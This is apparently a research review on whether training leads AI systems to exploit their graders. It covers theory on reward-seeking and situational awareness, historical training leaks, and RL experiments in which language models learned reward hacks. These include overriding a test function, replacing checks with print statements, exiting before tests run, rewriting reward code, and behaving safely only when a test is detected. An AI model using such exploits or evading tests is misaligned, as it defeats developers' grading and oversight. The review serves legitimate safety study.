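An argument from simplicity also supports Byrnes, but it is more convincing for a system that has only seen chess positions than for a language model. Even if a predictor contains a planner, the planner needs some account of what its outputs do. One account is that they change the state of a computer on Earth. A much simpler one is that each output is compared with the next piece of data, and nothing else exists. Both fit everything that has happened in training, so a learner that prefers simple explanations should settle on the second. But a language model already has to represent Earth,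 its computers and its AI companies to predict text about them, so the first account adds only one further statement, that the model is itself a program on one of those computers.

A coding model trained by RL is closer to the robot than to the predictor. It has to plan to do its job, so Byrnes's argument that a model without planning would be simpler doesn't apply to it.

### Knowing how training works and knowing "this is me"

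The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written on whether AI systems would scheme, distinguishes a model's general knowledge of the world, including how AI training works, from its self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of where it is in that world. Similarly, a passenger who reads that the noon ferry has a leak will look for a lifejacket only after realising that they are on the noon ferry.

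A model needs only general knowledge to explain what a loss function is, write a story about a program that cheats in training, or find the weak point in someone else's grader. Next-word training rewards these abilities because people write about such things. It is less clear that this training rewards a model for applying the knowledge to itself, since people wrote most of the text, and a model that took every "I" to mean a language model would predict it badly.

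A model with self-locating knowledge could infer that something is scoring its output and that the hidden word is stored nearby. But knowing that it is a language model would not be enough to carry out the plan in the ferry story. The model would also need to know that it is in training at that moment and where this particular training program keeps its answers. Developers can teach a model once that it is a language model, because this is true of every copy at every moment. Whether it is in training changes from one use to the next, so the model has to infer this from clues in its input. The location of the answers depends on the details of the training program, which may never appear in the training text.

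A model without tools has few ways to fill in these gaps, but a coding model can fill some of them by listing a directory. If it finds a folder named "solutions", it doesn't need to know that it is a model in training, because the folder's name suggests what is inside. Self-locating knowledge matters more for exploits that depend on who is watching. For example, a model that behaves well in training in order to behave differently afterwards has to tell whether it is still in training.

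### The fact or the recorded value

A model could know exactly what situation it is in and still not try to raise its score. How it would use that knowledge depends on what it has learned to aim for, and the training data may not determine that.

Suppose a program learns to estimate the water temperature at a ferry landing. A sensor takes a reading, a computer stores it, and the loss compares the program's estimate with the stored number. After thousands of accurate readings, the program may have learned to estimate either the temperature of the water or the number in the file. Both give the same estimates and the same loss as long as nobody interferes with the sensor. But if someone holds a cup of hot tea against the sensor when the water is at 14 degrees, a program that learned to estimate the water temperature would still estimate 14, while one that learned to estimate the stored number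 would estimate 60.

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed a version of this, describing a predictive model as if it looked at the world through a fixed set of cameras. For a language model, the cameras are whatever processes turn events into training text. Training doesn't fully determine what the model takes those cameras to be. Hubinger and colleagues still considered prediction the easiest goal to give a model reliably, because it is simple. They also thought the case for deceptive alignment was much weaker for predictive models than for others.

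Next-word training already rewards a model for predicting what a document says, even when the document is wrong. If a travel writer gives the wrong departure time, the target is the wrong time, so a model that predicted the correct one would have a higher loss. Errors in preparing the data have the same effect. If a file converter garbles every apostrophe, the model learns to predict garbled apostrophes. It is still unclear whether the model predicts what such a document would contain or what the computer training it will compare its output with. The two predictions would differ only if the training run had a fault or an exploit.

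A model that predicts the record will not necessarily try to change it. The program at the ferry landing could predict a reading of 60 degrees when it detects the tea, without arranging for the tea to be there. Predicting the record would become an exploit only if the model also did what Byrnes calls 4th-wall-breaking processing.

An agent that acts in the world combines them more easily, because it can test which of the two it has been earning reward for. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made this argument in 2022. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting paper with a 1 on it in front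 of the camera.

Some invented figures show how little suspicion the agent would need to try the test. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by honest work and has 1,000 steps left. If the reward is what the camera sees, the paper adds 0.4 per step, or 400 in total. If the reward is the number on the box, assume the agent loses one step's reward, 0.6, before removing the paper. The test has a positive expected value if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 0.15%. If the agent cared about only one more step, the probability would have to be above 60%. Farquhar and colleagues found the same effect of horizon with their block-pushing agents.

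The argument assumes that the agent already chooses its actions to maximise future reward. It also assumes that the agent thinks of the camera hypothesis, doesn't start out strongly biased against it, and can test it without losing much reward. A developer could increase that loss by checking the camera and shutting down any agent that covers it.

The ambiguity would remain even if developers deliberately interfered with the sensor during training and used a second thermometer's measurement of the real temperature as the target. The program would learn not to rely on a sensor with tea against it, but the training computer would be storing the second thermometer's readings, and the same ambiguity would apply to those.

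Rewards have a similar problem. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible actions and the state of the world. If two models behave identically in training, one to do the task and the other to get the reward, such a reward can't favour either. The post argues that a future brain-like AI trained this way would pretend to cooperate while looking for opportunities to escape control.

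### Does reward become the goal?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an influential argument in 2022 that such a model would go after its score. She imagined a company that trains one model on a very wide range of computer tasks and rewards it according to human ratings. The raters make mistakes, and they sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. On those occasions, a model that always does what the developers intend earns less reward than one that understands the raters and does whatever they will rate highest. Cotra called the second strategy "playing the training game". It includes being honest and helpful whenever that earns the highest rating, so the model would look well behaved for most of its training.

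Suppose the raters' mistakes reduced the straightforward model's reward by 5%. Under the RL update rule used earlier, training-gaming that starts in 1% of attempts would take about 2,160 steps to reach 50%, compared with 155 steps for an exploit with a reward advantage of 0.7. Training would favour training-gaming less strongly than that exploit, but would favour it on every task where the raters are fallible.

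Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann describe a related development they call situationally aware reward hacking. A model with little self-knowledge exploits whatever reward errors it comes across, but one that has information about its supervisors can choose exploits based on whether anyone would notice. If the developers penalise every exploit they find, training favours the ones they miss.

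Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same year that reward is not the optimization target. Reward in RL is a number that the training program uses to change the weights, strengthening whatever computation led up to it. Despite its name, it is not something the model receives and enjoys. Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. When the button is pressed, the AI is processing information about trash and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to act on that information. The AI may later learn what the button does. It could then foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more, but nothing in its history gives it a reason to want that.

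Some theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that certain RL methods will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. In value iteration, for example, the program keeps a table with an estimated value for every state. A large reward in a distant state raises the values of the states next to it, then of their neighbours, until the agent heads for it from anywhere. Turner replied that if such a guarantee applied to people, their learning would force them to become drug addicts. The guarantees cover methods that consider every state, or agents that try every action often enough. A person who knows what a drug would do can decline to try it, so its reward never trains them.

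Critics have said that human beings aren't good evidence here, because a great deal goes on in the brain besides reinforcement. A more specific reply is that whether an agent aims at reward depends on how developers build it. Some agents contain a planner that predicts the reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction. These agents aim at predicted reward by design, so the argument about the box and the camera applies to them directly. A language model trained with an algorithm like GRPO has no such planner in its code, so it would aim at reward only if training had produced something in its weights that does so.

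For language models, the weakest point in Turner's argument is the claim that the model has no history of thinking about reward. The AI in the trash example didn't know about the button at first, but a language model has been trained on text about reward functions, graders and reward hacking before RL starts. If it reasons about the grader in even a few of its early attempts, and those attempts score better than the rest, then by Turner's own account of reinforcement, training strengthens that reasoning. Self-knowledge makes such attempts more likely, because a model has more reason to think about the grader if it connects that text with its own situation. The two sides therefore agree on how reinforcement works, but disagree about whether the model already reasons about reward in ways that training could strengthen.

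Their predictions differ most for a model that has never tried an exploit, such as one that finds a file of answers for the first time while fixing a program.

| What training has produced | What the model does with the file |
|---|---|
| Habits that preceded reward, such as debugging (Turner) | Carries on with the task, unless it opens the file by chance or as part of its usual search |
| An aim of scoring highly (Cotra; Ngo, Chan and Mindermann) | Uses the answers if it expects a higher score and doesn't expect to be caught |
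| A planner unsure what its reward depends on (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne) | Tries the file as an experiment, if trying is cheap |
| Within-universe prediction only (Byrnes) | Uses the answers if they appear in its input, but takes no action to get them |

Only a model's first encounter with such a file clearly distinguishes these views. Once the model has used the file and earned reward for it, all of the views except the last are consistent with the habit growing, and a pure predictor wouldn't be fixing programs in this way to begin with. A model that cheats at the end of a long RL run may have been aiming at its score from the start, or it may have cheated by accident early on and become steadily more practised.

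A model could also aim at a score in different ways, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research discusses several in *Fitness-Seekers*. A model might aim for high reward on the current episode, for strong reinforcement of each individual action, or for being deployed, whatever its reward. These aims lead to different behaviour around the file of answers. In an evaluation that doesn't update the weights or give any reward, a model that aims only for reward would have no reason to cheat if it could tell that no reward was on offer. A model that aims to be deployed might cheat there to get a better result, or leave the file alone if cheating could get it withdrawn.

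### What varied training favours

For most of this debate, both sides have argued from plausible stories. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace those stories with measurements. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits of a model become more common during RL. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait spread, so people who disagree about what training favours can compare their predictions. The researchers tested it on several models and RL setups.

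It matters which pressure is at work, because a trait can become more common during training without increasing reward. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, half careful and half hasty. The careful ones succeed 60% of the time and the hasty ones 20%. The model mentions its grader in 20 of the careful attempts and 5 of the hasty ones, and the mention has no effect on the result. Attempts with a mention still succeed more often, 52% of the time compared with 36%, because more of them are careful. As RL makes careful attempts more common, the share of attempts that mention the grader will rise from 25% towards 40%, then level off. Someone who saw only the rise might wrongly conclude that training was rewarding thoughts about the grader.

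The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks should favour strategies that work across environments, such as reasoning about what the grader rewards. The update rule used earlier roughly shows why. Suppose a model can improve in each environment either by learning a skill that is useful only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which is useful everywhere. Each raises the average reward by 0.7. At the start, the model uses the local skill in 1% of attempts and reasons about the grader in 0.1%. The program divides its training steps equally among the environments. A step in one environment improves only that environment's local skill, but it improves reasoning about the grader in all of them.

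With 5 environments, the local skills reach 50% after about 775 steps in total, when reasoning about the grader is still at about 0.2%. With 100 environments, reasoning about the grader reaches 50% after about 1,450 steps. By then, each environment has had fewer than 15 steps, and its local skill has risen only from 1% to about 1.1%. Reasoning about the grader reaches 50% first when there are more than around 10 environments. If it started ten times rarer, at 0.01%, that threshold would be around 92. These numbers are only indicative, because the calculation ignores competition between the two strategies within an attempt. But the toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar pattern, and the boundary between its two outcomes is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

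In the comments on *Physics of RL*, one reader pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, also generalises across environments. Another agreed and guessed that the same is true of most of the abstract reasoning skills that developers want. Training on a variety of environments helps all of these skills, and whether it helps reasoning about the grader more depends on how often each appears at the start and how much reward it adds. If reasoning about the grader adds 0.7 in one environment out of ten and nothing in the rest, its average advantage falls to 0.07, and it spreads ten times more slowly. Adding environments whose graders are hard to exploit could therefore slow its spread, while adding many whose graders share the same weakness would speed it up.

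The framework predicts what becomes more common, and a model could often reason about its grader without ever touching an answer file. Direct measurements of reward-seeking don't all agree so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reward-seeking increased over an RL run, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL.

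## Leaked answers found by optimisers with no self-knowledge

Optimisers were finding answers in their training setups long before a language model could reason about its grader. Researchers would try to train a network to recognise objects, or evolve a program to sort numbers, then get suspiciously high scores and trace them to a leak or a bug. Nothing in these systems represented what they were, or that anyone was scoring them.

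### A missing mask

The simplest leak in next-word training occurs when a programmer leaves out the mask that hides later words. A language model moves information between words by attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The mask sets the weight on every later position to zero. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) points out that predicting the next word is trivial without the mask, because the model already has the words that follow. If the training text is "The ferry to the island leaves at noon", for example, the model has "noon" available when it predicts that word.

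An untrained model guesses evenly among, say, 50,000 words. It gives "noon" a probability of 1/50,000, so the loss is ln 50,000, or 10.8. With no mask, the position of "at" initially gives an eighth of its attention to each of the eight words in the sentence, including "noon", so the answer is already in the mixture. Putting more weight on the next position lowers the loss in every sentence, whereas information about timetables helps in very few. Gradient descent therefore trains the model to copy the word to its right. Once the copied word's raw score is 17.7 above that of every other word, its probability is 0.999 and the loss is 0.001.

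This model has learned to do little except copy the next word, and that word doesn't exist yet when someone uses the model to write.

A loss that low would alert any developer. For comparison, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports an average loss of about 2.25 for a model with a billion weights trained at the AI company DeepSeek. A partial leak is much harder to notice. A leak that revealed one word in twenty would lower that loss to about 2.14, and the developers might think they had built a slightly better model.

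Wang and colleagues described a partial leak of this kind in Expert Choice, a method for models that contain many small subnetworks, or experts. Each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few experts. To balance the load, each expert processes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. Whether an expert processes a token therefore depends on the competing tokens, some of which come later in the text. This can happen even when the attention mask is correct.

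The researchers calculated that in a model with nine such layers, 16 experts per layer and an average of two experts per token, the assignments could carry about 50 bits per token. Identifying one token in their vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. To look for the leak in real training, they had the experts choose within smaller groups of tokens, and the loss dropped abnormally, by about 10%. Their own method avoids the leak by adjusting each expert's scores according to how many tokens it received in earlier batches.

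The 50 bits may overstate how much a real model can get. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) notes that if the computer stores an expert's cutoff score with limited precision, the total leak can't exceed the number of bits in that cutoff. The share per token then shrinks as the group grows, which fits the fact that the leak showed up in small groups.

Leaks like this still get into code. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, describe three in their own language-model software, none of which caused an obvious anomaly in the training records. One came from two steps that each shifted the text by one place. Each step was correct alone, but together they exposed a future token.

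The researchers then devised a test in which they run a model on a passage, change only the last token, and run it again. If "noon" becomes "six", everything the model computes for "at" and the tokens before it should stay exactly the same. They planted 192 faults in eight public models, and the test traced every one to the right layer. Inspecting the masks revealed none of them, because the faults were elsewhere in the network.

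The test also exposed a real leak in the published code for two models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. These models process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens, and an error in how the code passed information between chunks let later chunks affect earlier ones. The 48-token passages that Kim and colleagues normally used were too short to trigger it. Replacing the faulty step with the reference version closed the leak. The researchers tested the released code and not the original training runs, so we can't tell from the result whether either model had learned to use the leak.

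### Images that gave away the answer

Some of the best-documented leaks come from computer vision, where researchers in the 2010s were looking for ways to train networks on unlabelled photographs. One way was to set a puzzle whose answer was already in the photograph. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two neighbouring patches from a picture and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second had relative to the first. They hoped that a network would have to learn what a cat looks like to place its ear next to its eye.

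The researchers expected the network to find shortcuts for predicting the relative position of two patches. A line running from one patch into the next would reveal the answer, so they left a gap of about half a patch between them and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels. The network used colour fringes instead. A camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the image is a little smaller than the rest. This leaves faint green and magenta fringes that depend on the distance and direction from the centre of the lens. The network could use these fringes to work out where each patch had been in the photograph, which made their relative position easy to predict.

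When the researchers looked at which patches the network treated as similar, they found that some were matched with others from the same place in the frame, regardless of what the patches showed. To check this, they trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

They tried shifting green and magenta towards grey, and separately tried replacing two of the three colour channels with noise. The two remedies worked about equally well, but the first raised the error only to 0.321, so some information about position remained. Two years later, the fringes revealed the answer to a different puzzle, which compared tiles of a picture with a shrunken copy of the whole. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) describes using greyscale images for two-thirds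 of the training, which helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Removing colour entirely made the network less useful for other tasks.

In the next case, the leak came from the network's own arithmetic. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) gave a network two random crops of the same photograph. The network had to pick out the second crop from a long list in which all the others came from different photographs.

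The network used batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values computed for each image by the average and spread of the group it is processed with. The researchers split each batch of 256 images among eight processors, so each group had 32. Both crops of a photograph were processed alongside crops of the same 31 other photographs, while the wrong entries in the list came from earlier batches. The group's average and spread left a similar trace on both crops, so the network could match them by that trace without using what the picture showed.

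Accuracy on the matching task quickly passed 99.9%, but the accuracy of image classification using the network's representations soon fell. The researchers closed the leak by shuffling the second crops among the processors, so that the two crops of an image no longer shared a group. They say only that batch normalisation "possibly" leaks information, but the improvement after shuffling is good evidence that it does. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies, such as computing the average and spread across all processors or using a running average from earlier batches.

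### A leak that the network built

In CycleGAN, a method for converting images from one style to another, one network created a leak for another to use, whereas the fringes and the batch statistics were there whatever the network did. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and a second turns the map back into a photograph. Part of the loss measures how far the result is from the original photograph, which is therefore the second network's target.

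The reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, which shouldn't be possible from a map. A map omits the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so many photographs fit the same map. In one reconstruction, the pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared, although the map showed that area as plain grey.

When the researchers increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that looked blank. The first network was storing the photograph's details there, and the second was using them to reconstruct the photograph. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did saving the map as an ordinary JPEG. The researchers also edited a tree into a photograph and recorded the tiny changes this made to the map. When they added those changes to the original map, the second network drew the tree. They suggested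 giving the maps an extra channel to carry the missing details openly, but left testing this for later work.

Gradient descent can create a leak as well as use an existing one, provided every step of the leak is part of the formula that backpropagation differentiates. In CycleGAN, every step is part of the formula. The first network's weights determine the map's pixels, the second network takes those pixels as input, and the loss compares the second network's output with the photograph. Backpropagation can therefore calculate how to change each weight in the first network to hide the details better. It can't do this for a leak that passes through something outside the formula, such as a memory chip.

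### Exploits found by trial and error

Evolutionary algorithms don't need the formula. They make many copies of a program or design, change them at random, run them, and copy the best scorers again. Because they rely on the recorded score, they can find exploits that backpropagation would miss. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers in this field.

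GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In some experiments, the score measured how close a program's output was to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave a perfect score whenever there was no correct output to compare against. The other candidates then got perfect scores too, so the scores could no longer be used to select between them.

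GenProg had changed the score without getting the answer. In another test, it had to repair a program that sorted numbers, and was scored on whether the output was in order. It evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The researchers dealt with such exploits by correcting the scoring or forbidding certain actions.

The closest case to a gap between nominal and recorded loss dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Controllers scored better when they put less force on the aircraft. He expected good solutions to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. Some controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over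 to zero. These landings should have scored terribly under the formula, but the simulator recorded the lowest possible force. Feldt's work later contributed to the use of evolution to search for software bugs.

Evolution can also exploit a leak in the order of the examples. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learned during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every item right by doing the opposite of whatever had been correct for the previous item. Putting the items in random order removed the leak.

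Another story in the collection bears on whether a system needs self-knowledge to behave differently when it is being tested. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the rates began to rise again.

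Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly outside it. He made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but the organisms then evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their copying. One that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and, if it passed, about a 50% chance of speeding up outside it. Finally, Ofria measured copying rates in the main simulation and removed any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

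At first the organisms needed only a cue that differed between the test and the rest of their environment, and later they needed no cue at all. Similarly, a language model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere might have learned to respond to some feature of the training inputs without knowing that it is in training.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often evolution ends in an exploit. But they say the most common surprise in their field is probably a difference between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

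### How common leaks are in published research

Leaks are also a common mistake in other sciences that use machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified errors affecting 294 papers. Every review found leakage. That count is too low, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (Jerdee, 2025), a Princeton thesis, used language models to search 5 million papers, doubled the number known to be affected and found signs of thousands more.

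These counts use a broader meaning of leakage. In some of the papers, the model's inputs contained the answer in another form. In one, the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. But in many others, information about the test examples had reached the model during training, so its test score overstated how well it would do on new cases.

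Brain scans are a common example. Each scan consists of many slices, and if researchers divide the slices at random, the same person's brain can appear in both the training and test data. The model can then recognise the person instead of the disease. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment in which accuracy was 94% when researchers divided a dataset by slice and 66% when they divided it by person. Only 2 of the 44 studies the paper reviewed met all three of its standards for credible results.

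*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found leakage in 74 of the 99 evaluations that gave enough detail to judge. Median accuracy was 97% in the evaluations with leakage and 86% in those without. The two medians come from different studies, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. The Alzheimer's comparison is more convincing because it used the same data both times.

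Some kinds of leak inflate results more than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) introduced leaks into 2,047 tabular datasets, one kind at a time, and measured how each changed the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Rescaling the data before setting aside the test examples, a common textbook example of leakage, changed it by at most 0.005. Picking the best of several models by test score added 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starting points added 0.045. Copies of test examples in the training data helped flexible models most, since they can memorise individual cases. These results may not carry over to text or images, but they suggest that choosing checkpoints by test score can inflate results even if no checkpoint has cheated.

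### Finding a leak without looking for one

An optimiser can find a leak without any self-knowledge if its search reaches it. The networks were already computing with the later words, colour fringes and batch statistics that leaked the answers, and random changes to one program were enough to delete GenProg's target files.

The fourth condition, that the habit carries over to new settings, has little support here. The network that used colour fringes had trained on 1.3 million photographs, many of which contained them. Given a photograph without fringes, it wouldn't have looked for some other trace of the lens. Ofria's organisms did get past a second version of the test, but this took many more generations of selection under the new rules, and no single organism worked out what he had changed.

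The optimiser found each of these leaks by making repeated small changes and receiving a score after each one. Unlike the model in the ferry story, none of these systems reasoned its way to a leak it had never met. A language model with tools can try a more direct approach because it has read about version control and answer files before it starts. Some have recovered the fix for a program from the project's history.

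## Experiments that train language models with a shortcut within reach

Researchers can test whether RL teaches a language model to exploit its training setup by deliberately leaving a flaw in the grader. They train the model on the flawed grader's scores and use a second, reliable grader only to measure how well the model actually does the task. They can also train a copy of the model with the flaw fixed to see how much of the cheating depends on it.

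Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. At first it could earn reward by flattering a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It had never had that access in training, but it occasionally rewrote the code to raise its reward. Training it not to use the earlier exploits made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

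Later experiments mostly apply RL in the faulty environment itself. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a testbed in which a coding model can edit its own tests. Without being prompted to, the model learned to replace the checks with print statements that can't fail. The researchers don't claim that developers normally allow this, since it is simpler to deny the model permission to edit the tests. Such experiments therefore show what happens when a training environment has a fault like this, but not how often real ones do.

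### A test function the model could replace

In one of the clearest cases, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. They didn't tell it that if it wrote its own function with that name, its version would replace the real one and could pass wrong code.

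Before training, the model tried the hack in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers sampled 256 answers per training step, so at that rate the model tried it about once every four or five steps, which was often enough for RL to find it. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps.

The researchers then tested the trained models on separate problems and varied the function's name to check whether the models had only memorised it. The models hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem but still supplied their own test function. Copies trained with the exploit blocked hacked about 0% of the time.

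Some of the replacement functions did nothing, and others printed the results without checking them. A few contained wrong expected answers that matched the model's wrong output.

A programmer who reads that run_tests() will evaluate the code might innocently write such a function, so the model's earliest attempts may have been a misunderstanding. The researchers tried one prompt that explained how the function checks the code and another that said the model's version would overwrite it. The model learned to hack under both, though only about 21% of the time with the first. They ran each variation once. So misunderstanding the prompt doesn't explain the habit well, but it could explain how the habit began, since RL reinforces an attempt that works, whatever the reason for it.

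### Told, taught or left to find it

Many models don't find the exploit on their own. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave open models a puzzle in which they combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also rewrite a second file, which contains the test. The researchers could measure cheating exactly by checking the arithmetic themselves. Of the eight models they trained by RL alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

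The researchers then trained the models that hadn't cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, before starting RL again. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is common practice, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Those few examples changed the outcome for several models. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its answers, although Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero throughout.

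The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B overrode the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its exploit unaided, changed the target to a number it could reach.

A model can also learn about exploits by reading descriptions of them. In their 2025 experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues described the exploits in some models' prompts and trained other models on invented documents about them. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their programming environment allowed three exploits: creating an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and changing the test report to "passed".

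The researchers trained four models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described these exploits. After this training, the models used the exploits very rarely when the prompt gave no hints, while copies that hadn't seen the documents never did. RL made hacking common in both sizes of Olmo 3, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't learn to hack. When the researchers instead described the exploits in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most runs.

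Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, also gave hints in the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The available exploits included exiting before the tests ran and hard-coding the expected outputs. In the runs where the model adopted the exploits, it was using them almost every time by the end of just 24 training steps.

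| Model and task | How the model learned of the exploit | Control | Hacking after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LeetCode problems | From its own attempts, given only the function's name | Exploit closed: about 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, number puzzle (Khalifa and colleagues) | From a few cheating examples | Cheating examples removed: near 0% | 96% |
| Olmo 3, programming problems (Golechha and colleagues) | From invented documents | Exploits closed | Common in both sizes |
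| Llama 3.3 70B, programming problems (Jose and Stastny) | From hints in the prompt | Exploits closed | Nearly 100% in runs that took it up |

In all four cases, RL reinforced an exploit that was available and that the model had tried. The experiments don't show whether self-knowledge played any part. The one with invented documents is most like the ferry story, because the models used something they had read about grading to get past a grader. But the documents described the same exploits that the environment contained, and a model could use a known trick for passing tests without connecting the text with its own situation. To test whether self-knowledge matters, researchers would have to train copies of a model that have the same information about the exploits but differ in self-knowledge.

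Behaviour that looks like awareness of being tested can come from a simple cue. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games" that the company's researchers presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference. In one, models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. They learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely otherwise, much as Ofria's digital organisms responded to the inputs of his test environment.

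In another game, a model had to report whether its own answers were right, and when audits were rare it learned to report every answer as right. Of the remaining games, one rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and another let a model submit its code in a file that also contained a score it could edit. Nobody told the models to cheat. They found some exploits by chance, which RL then amplified.

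### When hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that how often a model hacks at the start of training, taken alone, poorly predicts how soon hacking will take over, although the arithmetic of rare exploits suggests that more frequent hacking at the start leads to an earlier takeover. They recorded 325 RL runs on LeetCode problems with two sizes of Qwen3. In some runs the model could replace the test function, and in others it could earn full reward by passing only the example tests in the prompt.

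They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start reached this point later than models that had hacked less. The onset also depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

The simple calculation treats all problems alike, whereas SimHack, the researchers' simulator, tracks each one separately. It stores the probabilities that an attempt at each problem will be correct, a hack or something else. It samples attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities much as RL would. An update for one problem can affect the others, because a model rewarded for hacking on one problem becomes more likely to hack elsewhere.

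The researchers fitted these effects to ten runs of the smaller model, which has 0.6 billion weights. They then predicted the onset for the 4-billion-weight model under eight new training plans. Their predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. When they used five real runs of each plan to estimate the result of five others, the error was 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the plans well by how soon hacking would take over, with a correlation of 0.85.

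This let the researchers choose the order of the training problems using few resources. With the four orders they selected, the model trained for almost twice as long before hacking took over as it did with four baseline orders (an average delay of 96.6%). Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct attempts compete with the hacks. Sampling more attempts per problem also made hacking start earlier, probably because the model was more likely to come across the exploit.

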